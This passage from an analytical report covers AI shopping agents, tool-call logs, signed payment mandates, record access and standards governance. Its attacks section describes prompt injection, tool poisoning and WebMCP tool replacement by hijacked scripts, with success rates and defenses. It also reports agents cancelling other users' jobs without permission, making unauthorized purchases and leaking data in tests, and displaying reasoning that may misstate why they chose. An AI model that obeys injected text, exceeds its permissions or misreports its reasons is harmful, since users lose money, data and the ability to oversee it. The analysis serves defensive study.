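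| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In group orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request (for only a side dish, for example) about twice as often as the teams of agents did. In nearly all the team runs that reached checkout, the agent placing the order had been sent the request. But it had seen the request only 47% to 67% of the time, because it often checked out before reading its messages.

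In the computing task, many agents in large teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

These results don't apply to most shopping. The researchers designed the scenarios so that users' wishes would conflict, but two people can usually buy the same kettle without conflict. The results are more relevant to restaurant tables, medical appointments and concert tickets. The single agent in the experiment also had no interests of its own. A platform that served every customer through one agent would see all their requests and might favor the customers who paid it most.

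Better rules also removed much of the problem while letting everyone keep their own agent. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. Separate Opus 5 agents then succeeded 95.3% of the time, more than the single agent had without those instructions. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 45.5% without it.

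The check ran on the MCP server, so a restaurant could add one to its own ordering tool no matter which companies' agents its customers used. The check would give the restaurant a little more power to stop an order, but customers could keep their own agents.

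## Records of what agents did, and who can read them

A restaurant's ordering tool can block some bad orders, but others will get through, and the customer will want to know what went wrong. Whether they can find out depends on what the agent and the companies it dealt with recorded, and on whether the customer can see those records.

### Two logs of one purchase

Suppose a user asks for "a kettle with temperature control, up to $60", and the agent buys the K200 for $60. If it used the ordinary page, its log might look like this:

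```
14:02:11  open   https://kettles.example/kettles/k200
14:02:19  click  element 214 at (912, 406)
14:02:31  click  element 87 at (1004, 133)
14:02:44  click  element 319 at (930, 688)
14:02:47  page   "Thanks for your order"
```

If it called the shop's tool instead, the log might be:

```
14:02:11  call     buy_kettle
          account  customer-4821
          input    {"model": "K200", "max_price": 60}
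14:02:12  result   {"order": "A-7719", "model": "K200",
                    "quantity": 1, "total": 60}
```

| Question | Click log | Tool-call log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent buy? | Probably a K200, in an unknown quantity | One K200 for $60 |
| On whose authority? | Unknown | It used customer 4821's account, but nothing shows that the customer approved the order |
| Within what limit? | Unknown | $60, according to the agent |
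| Did the result match the request? | Unknown | It matched the call, but the log doesn't contain the request |

The tool-call log is clearly better, though its advantage is slightly smaller than the comparison implies. An agent provider can save a screenshot with each click, and the shop's order database contains the model, quantity and price whether the agent clicks or calls a tool. A person could piece together one purchase from screenshots in a few minutes. The difference matters more when a program has to check 10,000 purchases.

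The tool-call log can also hide an agent's mistakes. The agent supplied the $60 limit, so the log would be the same if the user had said $50 and the agent had misread it. Neither log shows that the user wanted temperature control.

### Web verbs and conditions that software can check

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, want sites to offer "web verbs", functions with defined inputs, outputs and behavior. A verb resembles a WebMCP tool, but it can also carry conditions for software to check before and after it runs. If a site offers no verbs, outsiders can write them by packaging the necessary clicks into a script. For the kettle, a verb might specify:

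```
kettles.example::buyKettle(model, max_price)
  before:  the customer is signed in
           listed price <= max_price
  after:   order.model == model
           order.quantity == 1
           order.total <= max_price
  log:     inputs, result and outcome of each check
```

If the shop had raised the price to $70, the check beforehand would fail and the verb would not place the order. If the shop added $8 for delivery at the last step, only the check afterwards would detect the charge. The user would already have paid, but the log would show which condition had failed, and the agent could try to cancel immediately.

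Whoever writes the verb also chooses its conditions, so a shop that adds surprise delivery charges could leave out the check on the total. The log would then show that the order had passed every check.

Jiang and colleagues built verbs for more than ten websites and tried over a hundred complex tasks, all of which succeeded. In one task, the user wanted three candidates for each of seven kinds of furniture, and then the best-rated combination that cost no more than $1,000. With verbs, the agent wrote a short program to search the 2,187 (3⁷) possible combinations. An agent that clicked through pages picked items one by one until it exceeded the budget, then stopped with some categories empty.

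Another task was to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance to several museums. The clicking agent put all the museums on a single route and used the length of that route instead of adding up the distance to each museum. Its clicks worked and its answer looked plausible. With verbs, a reviewer can see in a few lines of code whether the agent added up the right distances, whereas with a click log the reviewer would have to work this out from a long series of map searches.

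These two examples suggest that verbs make mistakes easier to spot, but they don't measure how much easier. Jiang and colleagues' only other support is a general argument, since the hundred successful tasks are evidence of reliability rather than of easier checking. Researchers could measure the gain by giving reviewers both kinds of log, with known errors in them, and recording how many errors they find and how long they take.

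How much of a task one verb covers also affects what the record contains. Jiang and colleagues warn that using one verb for an entire purchase could hide choices that an agent needs to see when comparing products. It would also hide those choices from a reviewer.

### What the user and the shop sign

Whoever keeps an ordinary log can also change it. Digital signatures make such changes detectable, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in 2025, uses them to record what the user and the shop agreed to. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how it works when the user is present:

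1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs a checkout offering one K200 for $60.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the order to the user. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, so no language model can misdescribe the order at this point.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, which produces two signed mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details.
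4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
5. The shop issues a receipt for the order, and the payment processor issues one for the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. This prevents anyone from attaching the user's approval of one kettle to an order for sixty.

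A user who expects to be asleep when the price drops can sign limits in advance. A simplified "open" Checkout Mandate might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [ { "id": "kettle",
        "acceptable_items": [ { "id": "K200", "title": "K200 kettle" } ],
        "quantity": 1 } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
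      "allowed": [ { "name": "Kettle shop",
                     "website": "https://kettles.example" } ] }
  ],
  "exp": 1797069600
}
```

An open Payment Mandate would contain the $60 budget. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final order with its own key. The shop checks the order against the user's limits on goods, and the credential provider checks the payment against the budget, so an order for sixty kettles would fail both checks.

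AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows a trusted agent provider to sign for the user with its own key once the user has approved, so the user doesn't need a signing key. But if the user later denies approving the order, the main evidence against them comes from the company whose agent placed it.

### How a dispute would work

To investigate a disputed order, someone would collect both mandates and both receipts. Following AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, they would then recompute the hash from the shop's signed checkout, verify the mandates and any limits, and confirm that each receipt belongs to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

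| Complaint | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent the wrong model | The shop agreed to sell a K200 | What was in the box |
| The agent bought sixty kettles | The user had signed a limit of one | Why the agent ordered sixty and why the shop accepted |
| The K200 has no temperature control | The user approved a K200 | What the user had asked for and what the agent said about the K200 |

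The complaint about temperature control is the hardest to resolve because every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. A mistake by the agent would leave much the same evidence as manipulation.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) likewise notes that mandates don't show whether the signed basket matched the person's request. It describes a proposal called RAILS that could help. RAILS would put the task and the criteria for accepting the result in writing, so the user could list temperature control as a criterion. It would also require evidence of at least a set grade for any settlement involving significant money.

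Better evidence still wouldn't determine who pays. AP2's scope excludes how disputes are resolved, how long companies must keep the records, and how anyone retrieves them. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't define reimbursement either. Card-network rules and consumer law would presumably have to settle those questions.

Banks often lack the evidence too. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a technical standards body owned by the major card networks, is working on a way for companies involved in a card payment to get that information.

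For now, few purchases are likely to leave a full set of signed records, because mandates work only where a shop has adopted them. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own.

### Who holds each record

Several parties hold pieces of the record of a kettle purchase, and most of them can read only their own.

| Party | What it holds | Who can usually read it |
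|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the agent's summary and the order confirmation | The user |
| Agent provider | The request, the agent's steps and tool calls, and often the pages it read | The provider. The user sees what the app displays |
| Browser | Pages visited, and any WebMCP calls it logs | The user, or the provider if the browser runs on its servers |
| Traffic intermediary | The time, network address and any signature of each request | The intermediary and the shop |
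| Shop | Page visits or tool calls, the account, the order and any Checkout Mandate | The shop. The user sees the order history |
| Payment network | The shop, amount, card and any Payment Mandate | The network and the banks. The user sees a line on a statement |

Gamba and colleagues say that only the provider running an agent can read its tool calls and data flows. This is slightly too strong, because a shop with an MCP server can log the calls it receives. But the shop can't see the calls the agent made to its rivals, and the user may not see any of the calls.

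AP2 doesn't automatically combine the signed mandates for a purchase into one record. The shop or the agent may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, while the bank's side of the transaction has only the Payment Mandate. The specification suggests using the payment's transaction ID to request the matching Checkout Mandate, but the current version doesn't define how.

The record fragments further if the agent passes part of the task to another agent. A2A, a protocol for doing this, lets an agent take on work without revealing its plans, prompts or tools. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, say this lets companies keep their internal workings private but makes it harder to verify the work and assign liability. They expect companies to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

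### What sites want to know about agents

Sites also have trouble finding out what agents are doing. In August 2026 the community group behind WebMCP discussed how sites could measure agents' visits, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Yoav Weiss, who raised the issue, wanted a site to be able to tell whether its tools work well at scale and to answer the question "Did the user achieve what they were trying to do?"

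A site can record some agent activity itself, such as when an agent activates a tool. But developers also want to know which agents their customers use, so they know which ones to test. Weiss suggested something like the user-agent string that browsers send. Dominic Farolino suggested that a site could register an address to receive reports about agents' visits, and that these reports could cover more than WebMCP. The group did not choose a design and agreed to continue the discussion.

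Such reports could be kept separate from the customer's session. The kettle shop might then learn that one agent fails in 30% of its attempts to order, without learning which customers use it. That would be enough to fix a faulty tool but not to investigate a particular order. If the shop could instead identify the agent during each visit, it could trace a bad order, but it could also block a rival's agent or charge its users more.

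It is also hard for a shop to tell whether an agent succeeded. If a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle and the agent buys it elsewhere, the agent has succeeded, but the shop's log shows an abandoned visit. Only the user or the agent provider can say whether the task went well, and the provider has a reason to judge its own agent favorably.

### Reasons and privacy

A log of tool calls shows that the agent bought a K200, but not why it passed over the other kettles. Many agents display their reasoning as they work, which could help explain the choice. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a study of 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) caution that visible reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the agent reached its decision. An agent might favor a shop because of its name, for example, but display reasoning that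 cites its returns policy. They also note that too much detail can overwhelm users.

A more complete log also reveals more about the user. The log of a kettle purchase is mostly harmless, but the same agent may order medicine, check a bank balance and read private messages. After a year, the agent's provider could hold a more detailed account of someone's life than any shop or bank does. Hackers could steal it, and the provider could use it for advertising or might have to hand it to a government.

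AP2 reduces this risk by giving each party only the information it needs. If the user's open mandate lists three acceptable shops, for example, the agent can show the kettle shop its own name and keep the other two hidden. The credential provider doesn't need to see the list of goods. But the agent provider may be the only party with the full record, which makes a dispute harder to investigate.

Some agents also stop recording on sensitive pages. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, which pauses their regular screenshots on sites such as banks and requires the user to supervise directly. This protects the user's privacy but leaves a gap in the record where a mistake could do the most harm. Oversight then depends on the user's attention, and Feng and colleagues warn that users may become complacent or distracted.

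### Access for users and outsiders

Records allow oversight only if someone affected can inspect them. Warner's bill would require agent providers to keep records and show them to users on request, which would help someone whose agent bought the wrong kettle. But Song and colleagues used thousands of requests to show that models favor certain sites, a problem that a single customer's log would not have revealed.

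Gamba and colleagues want outside parties, including public bodies, to be able to read agents' tool calls and data flows. They also propose a duty to users like the one financial advisers owe their clients. That duty would give an affected person grounds to challenge a specification such as MCP, using the audit record as evidence.

There is good reason to ask for more than disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to document how they rank content. Gamba and colleagues report that auditors have struggled to reconcile this documentation with what the ranking systems do, and that users haven't organized into a group that could act on the disclosures.

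However, giving public bodies access to everyone's tool calls would create a serious surveillance risk. A safer arrangement would probably let researchers test agents with invented customers, and let a regulator read a real customer's log only when that customer complains or a court approves. Outsiders could still find biases in an agent's choices, though they might miss problems that arise only with real customers' histories.

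### Stopping an agent partway

Live records are useful only if the user can act on them. Feng and colleagues distinguish between interrupting an agent, which pauses or stops it, and taking over, which lets the user control the browser or do the next step by hand. They point out that a stop button also needs a rule for actions already under way. The agent might abort at once, finish the current step or try to undo what it has done.

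If the user presses Stop just after the agent has ordered a kettle, and the agent aborts without waiting for the shop's reply, the user may not know whether they have bought it. It would be better for the agent to wait for the result, report it, and offer to cancel if the order went through.

Tool calls make it clearer which action the user is stopping, but they leave less time to stop it. In the shop experiment by Steiner and colleagues, agents with MCP tools needed about a fifth of the time that browsing agents did. A single call can place an order almost instantly, while a browsing agent has to get through several checkout pages. Users can therefore have better records of what an agent did but less chance to intervene, so approval before an important call matters more as agents get faster.

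Users can get some of that protection from standing rules, such as "ask me before spending more than $40". Feng and colleagues found that some systems let users set such rules, but warn that an agent might subtly nudge people to approve its requests. AP2 also lets a shop or credential provider send an unattended purchase back to the user for approval when it can't tell whether the order meets the user's limits. This helps when an overconfident agent doesn't ask, but a shop that wanted to discourage agents could use it to interrupt their users constantly.

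Feng and colleagues argue for regulating these controls directly. Laws in the US, UK, EU and Canada already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, and a similar law could require agents to have a working stop button. Many companies already provide one because it makes their products easier to use, but they could remove it if tests showed that people completed more purchases without it. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with features that companies have less reason to offer, such as showing whether an agent's isolated environment is still secure. They also want independent evaluators to check that required controls work, since their study examined what the interfaces offered and did not test whether the agents stopped.

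## Attacks that agent interfaces make easier or harder

An attacker who can influence an agent may let it finish the user's task but also have it do something extra, such as send the user's address to a stranger. A stop button is little help if the user doesn't notice. Agent-native interfaces prevent some of these attacks, but they also give attackers new things to tamper with.

| Attack | Risk compared with clicking through pages | Who can best prevent it |
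|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in pages or tool results | Somewhat smaller, and partly moves into tool results | Agent provider |
| Misleading or replaced tools | New | Browser for WebMCP, agent provider for MCP |
| Malicious or altered directory entries | New | Directory and agent provider |
| Stolen credentials | Less to steal from each user, but more users exposed at once | Whoever stores the credentials, and the site that accepts them |
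| Data carried from one site to another | Mostly unchanged | Agent provider |

### Hostile text

An attacker could attempt prompt injection on the kettle shop's ordinary page through a customer review, an advert or a script. Anthropic treats all such content as a possible way to attack a browser agent. It says a misled agent can do a lot of harm because it can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

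The `buy_kettle` tool returns one line confirming the order, so an agent that uses it reads much less text written by strangers. But agents usually compare products before buying, and a tool for reading reviews would return the same hostile review as the page. The shop could label the parts of a result that its customers wrote, but the model would still have to treat them as information, not instructions. The agent provider has the most power to prevent this attack because it trains the model and decides what the agent may do without asking.

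Receiving outside text through a tool doesn't by itself make the text safe. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than when someone typed them into the chat.

### How often injection works now

Models became much more resistant to attacks during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacks cover coding, computer use and tool use, and are designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

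| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies published their figures separately and may have tested with different safeguards, so each company's improvement is more informative than the gap between the companies. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

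Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios as a browser agent, according to The Decoder. That is remarkable because OpenAI had warned as recently as December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported. But the result doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, an agent with a failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all 129 about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep looking for one the test missed.

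Small success rates also add up, because one piece of text can reach thousands of agents. In OpenAI's internal tests of injection through outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. At those rates, a hostile review that 10,000 agents read would mislead about 377 of them if they ran Sol and 21 if they ran Astra. OpenAI uses an automated attacker built to find weaknesses, so an ordinary scammer would probably succeed less often.

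Earlier results suggested that the type of interface mattered a great deal, but they compared coding with screen work, which differ in much more than the interface. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. A fair test of declared tools would run the same attacks on the same shop, once through its pages and once through its tools.

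Resistance to prompt injection mainly protects the user from strangers and does much less to protect a shop from a dishonest user. In tests without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared. A shop therefore still needs its own defenses against customers who use agents to commit fraud.

### Misleading and replaced tools

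An agent must read a tool's description before it can choose the tool, so attackers have a new place to put instructions, an attack security researchers call tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that an MCP tool's description enters the model's context when the agent's app registers the tool, so the description can influence the agent before it calls any tool. Ordinary injection texts mostly stop working when attackers move them unchanged into a description, so tool poisoning requires its own techniques.

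*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven MCP clients, the apps that connect agents to servers, under four kinds of tool poisoning. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards. Cursor, a coding app, was highly susceptible to several of the attacks, including hidden inputs and unauthorized tool calls. Malicious tool descriptions made credential theft, phishing and surveillance possible. The same server can therefore be fairly harmless in one app and dangerous in another, and users may not know how well their app protects them.

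With WebMCP, the shop writes its own descriptions, but its pages probably also load scripts from other companies for adverts or visitor statistics. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker could do by taking over one of these scripts in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. The browser setting that stops an embedded advert from declaring tools doesn't stop these scripts, because it applies to separate frames and they run inside the shop's own page.

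Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called a malicious tool and the tool sent data from the task to the attacker.

| What the script does | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a real tool and registers a fake one under the same name | 94% | 18% |
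| Registers the fake before the real tool | 100% | 17% |
| Adds a tool and describes it as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Hides that claim in a description of 1,203 words | 36% | 85% |

Replacing a tool usually broke the task, so a user might notice. Adding one is more worrying because the user would normally still get the sales report. Whether agents called an added tool depended heavily on its wording, and none called one with a neutral name and description. The very long description never worked on Claude but worked on Gemini in 72% of runs.

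The researchers also tried marking the malicious tool as read-only, a label meant to show that a tool changes nothing. A tool with only this label and an official-sounding name fooled the agents in 87% of runs of one task. In a separate test across all four tasks, a tool with the label succeeded only 6% of the time. The label's effect is unclear, but an agent shouldn't skip a safety check because of it.

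Better models are only a partial remedy. The older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for the "required step" description 74% of the time, and the three newer ones 59%. But removing and replacing a tool worked every time on the older models and almost as often on the newer ones. This may be because the fake has replaced the real tool before the model begins choosing which tool to use.

Two simple defenses reduced all the success rates to zero. Lee and colleagues prevented replacement by tying each tool's name to the source that registered it and refusing the same name from any other source. They countered misleading descriptions by limiting the data that tools from outside companies could receive. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

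These defenses may be harder to build into a real browser. Lee and colleagues simulated them outside the browser and used a script that imitates WebMCP in place of Chrome's own version. Browsers normally treat every script on a page as part of that page, whoever supplied it, so they would have to start tracking which script registered each tool. Meanwhile, a shop can reduce the danger by loading fewer outside scripts on pages with tools.

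Even before WebMCP, a hijacked script could read what a customer typed and change what the page showed. WebMCP also lets the script ask the agent for information that was never on the page, such as the user's original request or the result of an earlier step.

### Directory entries that change

People who connect an MCP server often rely on whoever listed it in a directory of tools, which they don't need to open the kettle shop's website. The server's owner may also change it after it has been reviewed. In September 2025, the software-security company Koi Security reported such a change in an unofficial server for sending email through the service Postmark. After a series of harmless versions, its developer released one that secretly copied every message to an outside address.

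Honest developers also make mistakes. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reports a scan of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Automated scanners can raise false alarms, and these figures don't show how many people use the faulty servers. They are also more than a year old, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

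A directory can review an entry again whenever its code or descriptions change, and the agent's app can refuse to call a changed tool until the user approves it. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar rule for WebMCP, where the agent would check its plan again whenever a tool is replaced or its description is edited. These checks can still miss changes, because when a server runs on its owner's computers, the owner can change what a tool does without changing its description.

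### Stolen credentials

A thief who copies the login cookies from a signed-in browser may be able to do nearly everything the user can. An agent that calls an MCP server can use a delegation token instead, and a token that allows only orders of up to $60 is much less useful to a thief.

However, hosted agents gather these tokens in one place. If a provider has a million users who have each connected five accounts, it stores five million tokens, and a single break-in could expose them all. A shop can reject a stolen token if the thief can't also sign with the agent's private key, but this doesn't help if the thief takes the key from the same provider. Short expiry times and low spending limits would still help in that case.

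WebMCP largely avoids this problem, which gives it a security advantage over an MCP server. Its tools rely on the user's existing sign-in, so the agent doesn't need a separate token for the shop.

### Data carried from one site to another

Browsers have long prevented one website from reading another's pages. An agent can move information between sites as part of its ordinary work, for example by finding a delivery address in the user's email and giving it to a shop. It may also share more than a site needs. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, gives the example of a careless agent that types a social security number into a pizza site.

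Declared tools help when the site is honest, because a tool like `buy_kettle` takes only a model and a price limit. But a dishonest site can use its input list to ask for more. Lee and colleagues wrote input descriptions that encouraged agents to include sensitive details. With a suitable tool name but no other persuasion, these descriptions worked in every run with Gemini and in none with GPT-5.4 or Claude.

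Agents can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
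|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed these situations to cause trouble, so the rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use. With Astra, the policy reduced unauthorized transactions but not data leaks. This may be because an agent can easily recognize that it should ask before making a purchase, whereas pasting a sentence into a form looks routine. The email service and the shop each see only one end of the data transfer, so preventing leaks is mostly up to the agent provider.

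### The argument over WebMCP

On August 5, 2026, several of WebMCP's developers discussed these dangers with the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of new web features. According to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Farolino argued that many of the security concerns applied to AI agents in general. Agents already use ordinary pages, where they can mix up data or misrepresent their users, and they would still do so if WebMCP failed. No browser function can stop Claude from reading someone's email and entering the details on the wrong site, so Farolino wanted that problem solved at a different layer. Sarah Drasner, who also supported the proposal, said reviewers should compare what happens with and without WebMCP.

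Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, accepted that agents already carry these risks. But Atkinson said that WebMCP would bring AI agents into the web platform itself, where additions should improve on current conditions, and that adding it before the security problems were resolved would make things worse. In July, Atkinson had warned that approval would standardize "a whole new set of security and privacy holes" with no known solution. Lola Odelola, who chaired the August meeting, added that the W3C shouldn't standardize a practice merely because the industry already follows it.

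Farolino's argument is convincing for hostile text and for data carried between sites. Both problems exist on ordinary pages, and agent providers have to deal with them whatever browser makers do. The argument is much weaker for the tool-replacement attack that Lee and colleagues studied, which depends on a list of tools that scripts can change during a visit. Ordinary pages have no such list. Newer models hardly resist the attack, and the browser is the obvious place to stop it.

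Atkinson's position also has a weakness, because rejecting WebMCP would leave agents clicking through pages, where nobody has fully solved these problems either. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark favorable to WebMCP, argued in the same review that a dedicated interface provides one clear place to control and monitor agents. That is true only while agents use the interface, and an agent that can't find a suitable tool will go back to the page and its hostile reviews.

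The stronger reason for caution is that a web standard is hard to change once sites depend on it. An AI company can retrain its model next month, but a browser maker that tightens the rules for registering tools could break every site that relied on the old rules. It therefore seems sensible to decide before WebMCP ships who may register or replace a tool, without waiting for a general solution to prompt injection.

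Work on security has progressed since the start of the year. In February, Di Maio (2026), writing from another W3C community group, objected that the security section of WebMCP's draft was empty while companies were already selling WebMCP security scanners. A draft threat model existed by August 20, according to W3C minutes. On October 26, the W3C TAG said it would publish a separate document on agentic browsing, including security, privacy and the delegation of identity. This plan partly follows Farolino's division of the problem. The TAG had not reached consensus on WebMCP, and it listed other concerns that WebMCP's developers should address before release.

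### Approved lists and shared failures

These attacks give people good reasons to rely on a few large companies. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and monitors all tool use by Astra for misaligned behavior, which it says takes significant computing power. A small agent provider can't easily match that. It can build its agent on a large company's model, but then it depends on that company. A bank that compares the injection results might admit agents from only two or three providers, which would shut out someone who runs an open-source agent at home.

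Directories benefit in the same way. The more often people hear about altered servers, the more they will want somebody to review each one, and that reviewer can then keep a shop out. An approved list can make users safer, but its owner can also cite security to exclude a competitor, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the security concern is genuine.

Some defenses apply equally to famous and unknown agents, so no one has to decide which companies are trustworthy. A token can cap spending at $60, a shop's server can reject orders for more than ten kettles, and a browser can stop one script from replacing another's tool. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, these limits stopped the data from getting out even though the agents were still fooled. Such limits work less well for personal information that an agent has a legitimate reason to carry, so some pressure to use trusted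 providers will remain.

Relying on a few suppliers also means that one flaw can affect nearly everyone. In December 2021, a critical flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging library used in a huge range of Java software. The flaw let attackers run their own code on affected servers. A fix came out quickly, but in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, the US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

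A widely used agent, browser or MCP library could fail in a similar way. Suppose a million people use agents, and each component has a 2% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If everyone uses the same component, there is a 2% chance that all million are affected. If ten independent components serve 100,000 people each, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 18%, but a failure will usually affect only 100,000 people. The expected number of people affected is 20,000 in both cases.

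A shared component may well be safer than ten competing ones, since more people test it and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. But users may have nothing to switch to while they wait for that fix. Ordinary web pages reduce this danger, because a shop could turn off a faulty tool and keep selling through its checkout page. W3C TAG warns that some websites could eventually stop working for people who use a mouse, keyboard or screen reader, and a shop that had let this happen would not have that fallback.

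## The bodies that write the standards

W3C's architecture group can warn against websites that only agents can use, but its reviews are advisory, so it can't stop Google from shipping WebMCP in Chrome. It has no authority over MCP, which belongs to a foundation that AI companies and platforms fund.

### Who decides what MCP permits

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large companies adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. W3C's minutes for December 11 present the transfer as an answer to its architecture group's worry that MCP would not last.

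Eight companies are top-tier members of the foundation: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each can appoint someone to the governing board and the technical committee. The board controls the budget, strategic investments and membership criteria. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, after 97 joined at once, but a member's influence depends on how much it pays.

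The board doesn't write the protocol itself. Suppose a consumer group wants to change how agents buy things. The MCP specification has recommended that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and the group wants to make this a requirement for purchases. It would have to go through these steps:

1. The group publishes a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which anyone can do.
2. It finds a sponsor among the maintainers, the people who look after the protocol.
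3. The core maintainers discuss the proposal at one of their fortnightly meetings and publish notes.
4. They accept it, reject it or ask for changes. The lead maintainers can veto the decision.

The foundation's supporters say this arrangement is neutral. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, said at the launch that paying dues doesn't buy control, because each project's technical leaders set its direction. The eight companies also compete with one another, so each has a reason to stop the others from changing the protocol to favor themselves. And because the specification has an open license, anyone can copy it and develop a rival version.

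Gamba and colleagues object that the consumer group had no formal standing, so it could comment but could not appeal a rejection on the grounds that the rejection harms users. The board has no public-interest mandate either. Gamba and colleagues also say that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals. This overstates the board's role, but several senior maintainers work for companies with board seats, so the board and the maintainers are less separate than they look.

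The foundation therefore seems fairly neutral between companies, but not between companies and users. Anthropic would find it hard to change MCP in a way that hurt Google, but much easier to make a change that suited all eight companies and hurt people buying kettles. The right to copy the specification is little help to those buyers, because a rival version is useless until the agents they use support it.

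### Apple's objection to WebMCP

W3C distributes votes more evenly, with one for each member organization (W3C minutes, June 2026), so Google has no more votes than a small charity that joins. The members also elect the Technical Architecture Group (TAG). Eight nominees are running for five seats, and W3C expects to announce the results on December 18 (W3C, 2026). But people who only use the web have no vote, and following a standard through years of meetings takes staff that few user organizations have.

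WebMCP came from Google and Microsoft. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group lists three editors of the WebMCP specification, two from Google and one from Microsoft. On June 11, 2026, the team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, formally opposed the proposal.

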